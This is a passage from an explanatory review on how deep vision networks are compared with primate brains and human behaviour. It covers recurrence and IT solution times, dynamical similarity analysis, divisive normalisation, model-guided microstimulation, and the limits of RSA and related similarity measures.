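The team then used the attention maps to predict fMRI responses from eight other people. Maps from models with convolutional encoders predicted the responses better, while the choice of decoder had no overall effect. The maps predicted parietal cortex, which helps to direct attention, less well than visual areas. That may be because the people in the scanner had to keep their eyes still and were not describing anything. The same attention weights can therefore match human gaze and human brain activity to different degrees.

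### The same regions, used differently

A map also depends on how researchers compute it. Christian and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which gradient-based maps, like those of Fel and colleagues, were better than a model's own attention weights at predicting where people look. Chang Ortega and colleagues had to adapt the gradient method when they compared their partly generative networks with ClickMe. Their classifier worked on a compressed version of each image, so they measured its sensitivity to the compressed values instead of the pixels, to keep the compression step from dominating the map.

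Maps can disagree even when models predict people's judgements equally well. In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic 1,367 AI-generated images looked to people. Several reached about 80% of the human ceiling. Retraining the same design usually gave similar maps, but maps from different designs agreed only weakly. Two of the networks had mostly learned to predict image quality, which is related to authenticity, so their maps did not explain judgements of authenticity.

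Even if the maps agreed, a person and a network might use the same region differently. On a zebra's flank, for example, the person might use the curve of the outline while the network uses the spacing of the stripes. Fel and colleagues therefore tested both where the important regions are and how people and networks use them. They hid most of each Clicktionary photograph, revealing between 1% and 100% of the pixels that players had found important. People had 550 milliseconds to see the picture and decide whether it showed an animal. The team plotted people's accuracy against the proportion revealed to get a psychophysical curve, then compared it with the networks' curves.

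An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same relative accuracy. Training with the neural harmonizer brought its accuracy curve much closer to the human one, although the training did not require this. Among the networks without that training, BagNet-33 matched the human curve most closely. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches and ignores how they are arranged. People use the arrangement of an object's parts, so a model can closely match the human curve while processing images differently.

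## Computation: testing operations by time course, parts and interventions

Researchers study computation in brains and vision models much as an investigator might distinguish bubblesort from quicksort. Both programs return identical lists, but the investigator could tell them apart by timing them. Doubling the length of a list makes bubblesort take about four times as long, while quicksort usually takes only a little over twice as long. The investigator could also examine each program's parts, or disable a part and see what goes wrong.

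### Images that the brain takes longer to resolve

In a feedforward network, signals pass once from the first layer to the last. In the ventral stream, which is recurrent, signals also travel sideways within an area and back from later areas to earlier ones. Recurrent processing takes extra time, and primates can recognise an object within about 200 milliseconds, so it was plausible that recognition at a glance doesn't depend on recurrence.

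Kar et al. (2019) tried to disprove this. They reasoned that if recurrence matters, some images should be easy for primates but hard for a feedforward network, and the brain should need longer to resolve them. They collected 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and planes, many of them partly hidden or on cluttered backgrounds. Each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and the viewer then chose between two objects. Two monkeys and 88 people did the task, and the team fitted a readout to AlexNet so that it could do the same.

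The team scored primates and AlexNet on each image using d′, which measures how well an observer can tell the objects apart (0 means guessing). Primates scored at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet on "challenge" images, and the two scores differed by no more than 0.4 on "control" images. The team could see no visual property that separated the two sets.

They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). They fitted a readout to the recordings from each 10-millisecond window and checked how accurately it identified the object. An image's solution time is the moment when this accuracy reaches the monkeys' accuracy on that image.

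| | Control images | Challenge images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 149 | 266 |
| Share that IT activity resolved | About 97% | About 91% |
| Median solution time | 115 ms | 145 ms |

IT began responding to both sets of images at almost exactly the same time, so the delay of 30 milliseconds did not arise because the challenge images reached IT later. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the team equalised contrast and other simple properties of the images. The delay was about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys only looked at the pictures, and about 34 in earlier recordings from monkeys that had never learned the task.

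AlexNet's activations explained 44% of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds after an image appeared. Between 150 and 200 milliseconds, they explained less than 20%. The network was therefore a fair model of IT's first response but a poor one of the later response, when IT resolved many of the challenge images.

Kar et al. also tested whether the later activity affects behaviour by following each image with a mask, which is thought to disrupt recurrent processing. When the mask appeared after 34 to 167 milliseconds, it harmed performance on challenge images more than on control images. At 267 milliseconds, there was no measurable difference.

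These results show that the challenge images need more processing, but they don't measure the recurrent signals directly. Kar and James DiCarlo later obtained more direct evidence by temporarily inactivating part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with the ventral stream. According to Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates*, the inactivation impaired recognition of late-solved images more than of others, and reduced object information in IT specifically for the late-solved images.

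The timing study by Klein, Brendel and Wichmann found that giving people less time does not make their errors more like a network's. The masking result may be consistent with this, because Kar et al. chose images on which AlexNet failed and primates succeeded. Cutting processing short could make people fail on more of those images without making their errors on ordinary noisy or blurred photographs more like a network's.

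### Can extra layers replace recurrence?

A recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward network. If a layer feeds its output back into itself four times, five layers in a row with identical weights can perform the same calculation. A deep feedforward network might therefore approximate with additional layers what the brain does by reusing the same circuits.

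Kar et al. found signs of this. Networks with more than 20 layers explained about 6 percentage points more of the variance in IT's late responses than eight-layer networks did. The deeper networks also failed on fewer images, and the images they still failed on had even longer solution times in IT. CORnet, a four-layer recurrent network from the same family as CORnet-S, also predicted the late responses better than the eight-layer networks did. Its early passes were better at predicting IT's early responses, and its later passes were better at predicting the late ones.

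The match between CORnet's passes and the time course in IT is better evidence for recurrence than the higher score on late responses, which deeper networks also achieved. It is not conclusive, because the successive layers of a feedforward network might match the time course in the same way.

A later study of behaviour found little benefit from recurrence. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, altered 80 pictures of objects in 16 ways that earlier work had linked to recurrent processing, such as hiding or deleting parts of the objects or adding clutter behind them. They compared answers from 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 milliseconds, with those from fifteen networks. Some networks had sideways connections, some had feedback, some had both and some had neither.

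Larger networks, recurrent or not, were more accurate, and the alterations that made recognition harder for them were more similar to those that made it harder for people. Among recurrent networks, but not feedforward ones, larger models matched people's confusions between objects less well. Different kinds of recurrence produced mostly similar patterns of performance, although neuroscientists attribute different roles to them in the brain.

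The two studies are compatible. The brain may need recurrence to recognise difficult images quickly with a limited number of areas, while an engineer can get similar accuracy by adding layers to a model. Accuracy on difficult images therefore can't show whether a model uses recurrence as the brain does. The recurrent networks in the 2025 study were fairly small and trained on still photographs, so the results may not apply to other forms of recurrence.

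### Comparing the rules that govern changing activity

Kar et al. compared a network's activations with IT's response at separate moments. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) instead compares the rules by which two systems move from one state to the next. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced the method in 2023. It has four steps:

1. Record the changing activity of each system.
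2. Expand each recording, usually by listing the activity at several recent moments alongside the present activity. A complicated rule for the present activity alone can become nearly linear when written in terms of this longer list.
3. For each system, fit a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. Call the two matrices A and B.
4. Find the rotation or reflection, C, that makes the matrices as similar as possible, and measure the remaining difference.

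The result is the distance

d(A, B) = minimum over C of ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

‖ ‖ measures the overall size of the difference, as in the formula for Procrustes distance. C converts one system's coordinates into the other's, and C⁻¹ converts them back.

Suppose two systems each have two units, whose joint activity moves around twelve points arranged like the hours on a clock face. The activity advances by one hour at each step in the first system and by five in the second. Both systems visit all twelve points, so comparing the points alone would show no difference. But the distance between their rules, which are rotations by 30 and 150 degrees, is 2.45, close to the maximum of 2.83 for two such rotations. If the second system moved by one hour anticlockwise instead, the distance would be 0, because a reflection turns one rule into the other.

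*Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested DSA on small recurrent networks that learned decision tasks, such as remembering which of two signals had been stronger. Some networks were trained on parts of a task before learning the whole. The more parts a network had been trained on, the more its dynamics should have resembled those of networks trained freely on the whole task. DSA showed this pattern, but CKA and Procrustes distance did not. DSA had only a slight advantage on simpler simulated systems with added noise.

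Later papers have addressed several weaknesses in the method. One is that the experimenter has to choose how many dimensions of the expanded recording to keep, which can introduce spurious patterns if the number is too high or lose real ones if it is too low. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) chooses the number automatically by estimating which dimensions stand out from random noise. In one test, with a three-dimensional system hidden in 128 noisy measurements, the procedure recovered the correct number at moderate noise levels. The paper also speeds up the search for C, so researchers can compare many more networks.

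The original method also does not account for inputs. Two identical networks could appear different if one received a still photograph and the other a flickering one. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) separates the changes that come from a system's own activity from those that come from its input before comparing systems. This matters for vision because images constantly drive the visual system.

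A more basic objection is that C, as a rotation or reflection, may be unable to match two systems that follow the same rule. In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) argue that two systems follow the same rule if every state of one can be paired with a state of the other and the pairs still match after each step. Suppose that one system halves its activity, x, at each step. Another represents the same quantity as x³, so its activity falls to an eighth of its value at each step. The states always correspond, but the fitted matrices are the single numbers 0.5 and 0.125, and no rotation or reflection can remove the difference of 0.375.

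Comparing linear descriptions can also make two different systems look the same. Godara and colleagues consider a system that shifts endless sequences of 0s and 1s by one place, and another that does the same with sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. The complete linear descriptions of the two systems can be aligned perfectly. Yet their states can't be paired one to one so that the pairs still match after each shift, because four sequences repeat every two places in the first system and nine do in the second.

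Their alternative considers only alignments that come from a genuine pairing of states. When they described the same simulated systems in two mathematical forms, their method's distances correlated at 0.98 with the correct pattern, compared with 0.67 for DSA. But they gave the method a set of possible pairings that included the right one, and researchers comparing a model with a brain would not know which pairings to include.

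These tests used simulated systems and small recurrent networks, not image-recognition models and recordings from visual cortex. Applying the methods to vision will be harder. A network that processes a still image in one pass has no activity over time unless the experimenter treats its layers as time steps. At the 10-millisecond resolution that Kar et al. used, a 200-millisecond response provides only twenty time points per image.

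### Divisive normalisation

Some proposed operations are specific enough to test as separate parts. In divisive normalisation, for example, a unit's response is its input divided by the pooled activity of its neighbours. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* (2023) lists normalisation and recurrence among the principles that could explain how the visual system groups features and selects between them.

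Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026), in *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, use normalisation in a model of the path from the eye to V1. Leaving out scaling constants, and for positive inputs, their formula is

r_i = d_i^γ / (β + Σ_j H_ij d_j^γ)

Here d_i is the input to unit i from its filter and r_i is the unit's response. H_ij sets how strongly unit j suppresses unit i. The constant β keeps the response small when the input is weak, and γ controls how steeply the response grows.

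Suppose that β is 1, γ is 2 and every H_ij is 1. A faint test pattern drives one unit, and a mask drives its neighbour:

| Input from the test | Input from the mask | Response of the test's unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 / (1 + 1 + 9) = 0.09 |
| 3.16 | 3 | 10 / (1 + 10 + 9) = 0.50 |

The mask reduces the response to the test by more than 80%, and the test's input would have to be about three times as strong to restore that response. Normalisation therefore predicts that a strong mask raises the threshold for detecting a pattern, as it does in people. A very faint mask has little effect because its contribution is small compared with β. If units tuned to similar directions suppress one another more, masks whose stripes run in a similar direction to the test's should interfere most.

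A model that only adds patterns together can produce a threshold curve similar to the one normalisation produces when the experimenter measures the angle between activations (see the section on controlled stimuli). Looking at individual units can separate the two explanations. When the mask appears, the response of the unit that responds to the test falls under normalisation but stays the same in the additive model.

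### What happens when modellers add such parts

Building these parts into models has had mixed results. Local normalisation seemed to explain why Berardino and colleagues' two small models were better than a much larger network at predicting which small changes people notice. But in Feather and colleagues' tests, people recognised AlexNet's metamers much less often when the model had a V1-like first stage than when its activations were smoothed.

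Rodríguez and colleagues took a model that already had normalisation and added feedback from V1 to the relay between the eye and the cortex. Moderate feedback made reconstructions of the original image from the model's noisy activity more accurate. Stronger feedback made the activity unstable, and the error grew rapidly. The effect of a part can therefore depend on its strength as well as its presence. The model represents early vision and doesn't recognise objects, so the result doesn't show whether the same feedback would help recognition.

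Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence that the brain uses the added part. Suppose that a network's score for predicting V1 rises from 0.50 to 0.56 after its designers add normalisation. The new version may also have more parameters, use more processing steps and train differently, and any of these could explain the gain. To guard against this, Maniquet and colleagues built deeper feedforward networks with about as many parameters as particular recurrent ones. Recurrence improved accuracy, but no more than extra layers did.

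Showing that a specific effect disappears without the part is stronger evidence. In the worked example, setting the neighbour's weight to zero raises the masked response from 0.09 back to 0.50, while the response to the test alone stays at 0.50. Many changes to a network could improve its overall score, but far fewer would remove masking and leave everything else unchanged. If masking remained after the change, something other than normalisation must have been producing it.

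Deleting almost any part of a trained network may damage its performance, because the later layers have adapted to the earlier ones. Experimenters can check for this by removing a similar amount from elsewhere, or by retraining the reduced network. Retraining is a slightly different test, because the network may learn another way to produce the effect. A part that is necessary in the model may not be necessary in the brain, so researchers also need to intervene in the brain.

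### Using a model to choose where to stimulate cortex

In *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, researchers used a topographic version of ResNet-18 to predict the effect of passing a small current through one electrode in a monkey's IT. The model's units lie on a simulated sheet of cortex, so the researchers could simulate a current that affects one small patch of similar units.

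Two macaques had grids of electrodes in IT. The researchers recorded each monkey's responses to 4,000 computer-generated images and compared them with the responses of versions of the network trained on different image collections. They then placed a simulated grid on the network's sheet where the model's responses best matched the monkey's, pairing each real electrode with a location in the model.

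For each candidate electrode, an image generator produced sequences of seven pictures that gradually raised or lowered activity at that site. On each trial, the monkey saw one picture from a sequence for 200 milliseconds, then chose whether the sequence's first or last picture looked more like it. On half the trials, the researchers passed a 50-microamp current through the electrode during and just after the picture.

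In the model, they simulated the change in a unit's activity as

Δr = min(r₀ + g f, r_max) × exp(−distance / λ)

where r₀ is the baseline firing rate, f is the pulse frequency and g converts frequency into additional firing. The rate can't exceed r_max, which they set at 200 impulses a second. The distance λ grows with the current. At a distance of λ from the electrode, the effect is 37% of its value at the electrode itself.

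The researchers used the model to select the combinations of electrode and pictures that should shift choices most. They measured the shift as the change in area under the monkey's psychometric curve. In a second experiment, they allowed electrodes to be closer together, which gave them more candidates, but only one monkey could take part because signal quality was declining.

| | Experiment 1, monkey 1 | Experiment 1, monkey 2 | Experiment 2, monkey 1 |
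|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual shifts | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Average shift in the intended direction | Not significant | Not significant | Significant (p = 0.043) |

In the first experiment, the model's predictions helped to identify which combinations would have larger effects. Across both monkeys, the predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the shifts in choices, accounting for about 28% of the variation. However, stimulation did not reliably move choices in the intended direction overall. In the second experiment, stimulation did move choices in the intended direction, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations, but the model no longer predicted which combinations would work best and tended to overestimate the effects.

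Neither experiment therefore achieved both of the study's aims. The researchers also didn't test randomly chosen electrodes and pictures for comparison, so the significant shift in the second experiment doesn't show that choosing them with the model helped. The positive correlations in the first experiment are more interesting evidence for a computational match, because they test the model's predictions of what happens when brain activity is changed, not just its predictions of responses to more images. They suggest that the model's features are arranged similarly enough to IT's that a local disturbance has partly similar effects in both.

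The team also used an image generator to visualise the simulated effects. Stimulating a face-selective part of the model turned a cat's tail into a second face in one image and enlarged a bear's face in another. This resembles what a patient saw when doctors stimulated a face-selective region of the brain: illusory faces on objects. But the similarity is only qualitative, and the simulated current reached 1,000 microamps, twenty times what the monkeys received.

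### How silencing differs from stimulation

Researchers can silence any combination of units in a model by setting their activations to zero on every image, while leaving all the other weights unchanged. Stimulating a monkey's brain with an electrode is much less precise, because the current affects many nearby cells and the monkey's choices vary from trial to trial.

Stimulating neurons shows whether extra activity can influence a choice, while silencing them shows whether their usual activity is needed for it. Some neurons might affect a choice when a current drives them strongly but contribute little under normal conditions. Others might normally contribute, yet silencing them might not change the choice because other neurons carry the same information.

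Kar and DiCarlo inactivated prefrontal cortex, which is closer to silencing than microstimulation is. A matching experiment on a recurrent model would disable its feedback connections and measure how much accuracy fell on each image. If accuracy fell most on the same images as in monkeys, the model's feedback would probably have a similar function. If it fell equally on all images, or most on different ones, the feedback would have a different function, even if the intact model predicted IT well. The experimenters would also need to disable an equal number of other connections to check that the pattern was specific to feedback.

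### How much detail has to match?

A deep feedforward network and a recurrent brain may both apply several extra rounds of processing to a difficult image. They share a mechanism at that level of description, but not if the mechanism is defined by which connections carry the signals. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about which description matters, and about whether current evidence establishes even the more abstract match.

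On a widely used definition, a model explains a mechanism if its components and the relations between them correspond to the components and causal relations of the real system. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that this correspondence can hold at an abstract level, and that networks trained to recognise objects are already similar enough to the ventral stream to meet this definition. Biologists accept abstract mechanisms elsewhere. For example, "DNA makes RNA makes protein" usefully describes protein synthesis in very different organisms, although it leaves out most of the chemistry.

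In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić accepts that a mechanistic explanation can be abstract. But she objects that representational similarity analysis (RSA), which supplies much of the evidence, does not determine which abstract mechanism the network and the brain share. The answer depends on how researchers measure the difference between two patterns of activity.

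Suppose that three fruits produce these responses in three voxels: orange (1, 2, 3), pear (2, 4, 6) and lemon (3, 2, 1).

| Pair | One minus correlation | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Orange–pear | 0 | 3.7 |
| Orange–lemon | 2 | 2.8 |

The orange is more similar to the pear by correlation, because their patterns differ only in overall strength, but more similar to the lemon by straight-line distance. The right measure for studying the mechanism depends on whether the next stage of the brain uses overall strength to tell objects apart. Grujičić complains that researchers seldom check which measure reflects the information that later stages use.

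One of her examples is a 2014 fMRI study by Ramírez and colleagues of a brain region that responds to faces. They asked whether each neuron there prefers a single view of a face or responds similarly to mirror-image views, such as a face turned 45 degrees to the left or right. The data favoured the single-view explanation when the researchers used correlation, but both explanations fitted equally well when they used straight-line distance.

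Grujičić adds that even identical geometries can arise from different properties. If objects with similar shapes also have similar textures, a brain that tracks shape and a network that tracks texture may arrange them the same way. She concludes that current networks don't explain how the brain recognises objects. She thinks they don't even offer a useful account of how it might, because they don't narrow down the possible mechanisms.

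The first conclusion is well supported for RSA, but the second goes too far if it covers all evidence from networks. Kar et al. used the failures of shallow feedforward networks to find images that IT takes longer to resolve, and showed that such networks don't account for the later activity. This result narrows the possibilities without relying on RSA, although it leaves open whether a model should have recurrence or just more layers. Grujičić herself sets aside methods that compare systems by intervening in them, and regards interventions on neural populations as the best test of which measure is relevant.

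She also proposes a simpler test, in which researchers measure how similar many pairs of networks are internally and check whether the more similar pairs also make more similar errors on unusual images. A similarity measure that predicted shared errors would be more likely to reflect something the networks use for recognition. The correlation would not prove this, since networks with similar training might be alike internally and in their errors for separate reasons.

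Cao and Yamins's view would gain support if a single mapping between a network and the brain correctly predicted the effects of many different interventions. It would gain more if networks that shared an abstract description but differed in finer details made equally good predictions. Grujičić's view would gain support if networks with equal similarity scores predicted different effects from stimulating or silencing the matching sites. We can't tell from the microstimulation study which outcome holds, because it used only one type of network and so didn't test whether another type with an equally good fit would have predicted the same shifts.

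## What a match at one level implies about the others

Grujičić disagrees with Cao and Yamins about what researchers may conclude about a network's mechanism from its similarity to the brain. Researchers make such inferences between all three levels, and some are much safer than others.

The safest inferences start from computation. Two systems that apply the same operations to the same image, with the same numbers at every step, must also represent the image in the same way and give the same response. If they compute the same function by different operations, as quicksort and bubblesort do, only their responses have to match. Different responses to the same image rule out a shared function, but the difference may come from a part of the system that researchers aren't interested in, as when blurring the input made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like.

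Researchers seldom know the computation beforehand, so they have to reason from behaviour or representation instead.

### The same answers from different representations

The simplest case is a network with two layers and no non-linear step. The first layer multiplies an image's pixel values, x, by a matrix W₁ to give the hidden activations, h. The readout multiplies these by a second matrix, W₂, to give the output. Now take any invertible matrix Q, which means that another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo its effect. Multiply the hidden activations by Q and undo it in the readout:

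(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The output stays the same for every possible image. But the hidden activations are now Qh, and the distances between images have usually changed.

Suppose there are two hidden units and the readout adds their activations. Q multiplies the first activation by 10 and the second by 0.1, so the new readout has to multiply them by 0.1 and 10 before adding.

| | Original network | Rescaled network |
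|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations: dog | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) |
| Hidden activations: wolf | (2, 1) | (20, 0.1) |
| Hidden activations: truck | (1, 3) | (10, 0.3) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from dog to truck | 2 | 0.2 |
| Distance from wolf to truck | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| Outputs for dog, wolf and truck | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

The truck is the odd one out in the original network, and the wolf is the odd one out in the rescaled one. No behavioural test could distinguish the networks, yet the rank correlation between their dissimilarity matrices is only 0.5. A linear regression without a penalty would still predict one network's activations perfectly from the other's.

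Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices with which such a network can solve a given task as well as possible. The formula includes more solutions than Q allows, because the hidden layer can also represent details of the input that the readout ignores. For a network that learned where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found a solution in which the items' hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

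A representation is called task-agnostic if its similarities depend on which of the possible weights the network has, and task-specific if the training data fully determine those similarities. Researchers also tested a non-linear network with 1,024 hidden units that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. They could rearrange its activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its answers on the training set.

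### Why noisy weights narrow the choice

Random noise in an image affects the outputs of the original and rescaled networks equally, because W₂W₁ is the same in both, but noise in the weights affects them differently. If the first readout weight is wrong by 0.01, the output for the wolf changes by 0.02 in the original network and by 0.2 in the rescaled one.

Braun and colleagues prove that, for suitably scaled noise in the weights, the expected error is lowest when this sum is as small as possible:

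‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²

H contains the hidden activations for all the training images, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. For the three images in the table, the total is 17 + 2 = 19 in the original network and about 600 + 100 = 700 in the rescaled one. All the solutions that minimise this total are task-specific and have the same similarities between images. Robustness to noise in the parameters therefore requires a task-specific representation, but robustness to noise in the input and accuracy on new data do not.

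The digit-recognition network behaved much as the theory predicts. Braun and colleagues altered it without changing its outputs, by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding useless ones. When they added noise to the weights, the altered versions lost accuracy faster than the original. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

Connections between neurons also fluctuate, and common training methods favour small weights, so similar pressures may act on brains and artificial networks. Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why separate systems often develop similar representations, but they do not test the idea on brain recordings. In their simulations, linear predictivity depended more on whether the representations were task-specific than on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA was a reliable guide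 to function only when the representations were task-specific. A researcher would therefore need to know whether the representations are task-specific before inferring a shared function from a high score.

### The same representation with different answers

The same representation can also support different behaviour. In the original network, a readout that uses only the first hidden unit gives 1, 2 and 1 for the dog, the wolf and the truck, which distinguishes the wolf from the other two. A readout that uses only the second unit gives 1, 1 and 3, which distinguishes the truck. The dissimilarity matrix is the same in both cases.

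This seems to contradict Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, who prove that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. But they define both terms differently from Braun and colleagues:

| | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Same representation | Same similarities between images | Same information about the image |
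| Same function | Same outputs | Same information about the correct answer |
| Original and rescaled networks | Different representations, same function | Same representation, same function |
| One representation with two readouts | Same representation, different functions | Same representation, same function |

For Almudévar and Ortega, two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar for a task with correct answer Y if

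I(Z₁; Y | Z₂) = I(Z₂; Y | Z₁) = 0

Two representations are similar with respect to the answer, Y, if once either is known, the other adds no information about Y. Representational similarity is the same condition with the image, X, in place of Y. It implies similarity with respect to the answer, because if neither representation adds anything to the other about the image, neither can add anything about an answer that depends only on the image. The reverse does not hold, because two representations can both contain the answer but keep different irrelevant details, such as the background in one and the lighting in the other.

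A real readout can't extract every piece of information, so Almudévar and Ortega also define "usable" information as what a limited set of readouts can extract. The guarantee still holds if both kinds of similarity permit the same transformations and any two of these combine into another permitted one. The choice of permitted transformations affects which representations count as the same. For example, the original and rescaled networks have the same representation if any linear transformation is permitted, but not if only rotation and uniform scaling are.

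Almudévar and Ortega tested the theory on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 networks. They joined the first part of one network to the last part of another through a small trained layer, and compared the combined network's accuracy with that of the network that supplied the last part. They did this in both directions and kept the lower score. As representational similarity approached 1, almost every pair retained more than 95% of the accuracy, but so did many pairs with low similarity. Pairs also generally scored at least as well on 20 broad categories as on the 100 narrower ones within them, so networks that match on broad categories may still differ on narrower ones.

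The guarantee requires a perfect match, and comparisons with brains fall far short of one. Almudévar and Ortega also compared only networks of the same general type and did not include transformers. Even a perfect match with IT would show only that some readout of the model could reproduce people's answers, and the model's own readout might not.

Among trained networks, similar behaviour may still be a useful clue to similar representations. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) concludes that, under a broad set of conditions, two machine systems that make similar errors are also likely to have similar representations. This is compatible with the proofs, which show what is possible rather than what training usually produces. But vision networks often share designs and training images, so inferring similar representations from similar errors is riskier when comparing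 a network with a person.

### Features that dominate a representation

A representation's geometry may reveal little about some of the features a system uses. Suppose one unit represents an easy feature with the values 3 and −3, and another represents a hard feature with 1 and −1. A cut-off at zero reads either feature perfectly, but the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance, so it largely determines the distances between images.

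Trained networks tend to represent simple features more strongly than complex ones, even when they compute both equally well. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain this bias in *Representation biases*, using experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). A small network learned to report two features of a string of binary digits. The easy feature could be computed from a weighted sum of the digits, while the hard one needed a complicated non-linear rule. The network reported both perfectly on new strings, but in its last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%.

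Representational similarity analysis (RSA) was misleading as a result. A network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, but very different from one that computed only the hard feature. In some comparisons, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks.

Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and those features then take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute a hard feature in several ways that no linear transformation can convert into one another, so the feature's variance is spread over more dimensions and differs between networks.

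This affects the ceilings that researchers use for brain data. If two people represent an important feature in incompatible ways, neither person's brain will predict that part of the other's response, and the ceiling will leave it out. A model could then reach the ceiling without the feature. Something similar happened among the artificial networks. Networks trained on several easy tasks matched the networks trained on hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another, even though the easy-task networks could not do the hard tasks.

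An extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The computer's internal states look meaningless to anyone without the key, even though it carries out every step of the calculation. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such inefficiency may push brains and networks towards simpler representations. They also stress that the easy features in their experiments did affect the networks' answers, so RSA had detected only part of the computation.

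### Different features with the same geometry

Two systems can also have similar dissimilarity matrices when they use entirely different features. The networks that matched monkey IT by relying on a small patch are one example, from *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022). In another experiment from the paper, the team added a single pixel to each image in a standard collection, and the pixel's position indicated which of ten categories the image belonged to. They chose the positions so that categories that were close together in an ordinary network had pixels close together.

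A second network, trained on these altered images, learned to rely on the pixel. It classified images perfectly when the pixel was there and did little better than guessing without it. Yet on images with the pixel, its RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower on images without the pixel, and also when the pixel's positions didn't follow the ordinary network's geometry.

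To address the objection that real photographs are unlikely to contain such a carefully placed clue, Dujmović and colleagues ran another experiment in which they positioned the pixels using only the ordinary hierarchy of the categories, not the brain data. They placed the pixels for living things near one another, and those for human and animal faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. A network that relied on these pixels matched human IT as well as a normally trained network did, whereas randomly placed pixels gave a much lower score. Many features of real photographs follow a similar hierarchy. For example, dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture more than either resembles a ship.

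Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments do not show that such clues explain published results. But the experiments do show that a high RSA score is weak evidence of a shared computation unless researchers have varied the rival features separately. A later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, uses the same argument to explain how networks can have high RSA scores and still fail most psychological tests.

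Representation constrains computation to some extent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how far the same account of a mechanism can apply to two networks. The bounds depend on how well the networks' representations predict each other linearly. The paper warns that linear prediction may describe more complicated representations poorly.

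### Which measures track behaviour

Researchers who want to use representation as evidence about behaviour can choose the measure that works best for this in practice. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. They fitted a linear readout to each model and used error consistency and several other measures to compare the answers of each pair of models. They then checked whether pairs with similar answers also had similar representations.

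| Measure of representational similarity | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | 0.22 |

CCA finds the weighted sums of the two systems' activations that correlate most strongly. Like linear predictivity, it can stretch and mix activations, while the three measures at the top of the table preserve more of the overall geometry. Bo and colleagues think this flexibility explains the difference, since a trained network can predict an untrained one's activations well even though the two behave very differently.

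The ranking may depend on the choice of models. Several were untrained, and Procrustes distance was especially good at separating these from trained models, whereas linear predictivity was poor at it. A measure could therefore do well just by detecting training. The study also compared models only with one another, and a different kind of readout might have favoured other measures. The ranking also does not apply to every pair of networks. The original and rescaled networks behave identically, and linear predictivity would reflect this but Procrustes distance would not.

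### Scores that barely correlate

If a match at one level usually brought a match at the others, models that did well on one measure would tend to do well on the rest. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues tested this with scores from Brain-Score in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (2024). For the 80 models with a score on all 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was only 0.198. An earlier abstract of the same study, covering 95 models and 51 measures, reported an average of 0.161.

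Behavioural measures agreed with one another more than neural ones did, partly because many used the same data set. Ahlert and colleagues added two measures from outside Brain-Score for a smaller group of 42 models. One, agreement with people's odd-one-out choices, correlated more with V1 scores than with IT scores or other behavioural measures. The other, how well a model's important image regions matched people's, did not correlate significantly with any of the other measures.

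The low average shows that a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its other scores. It does not show that the underlying similarities are unrelated, because noise also weakens correlations. The expected correlation between two noisy measures is

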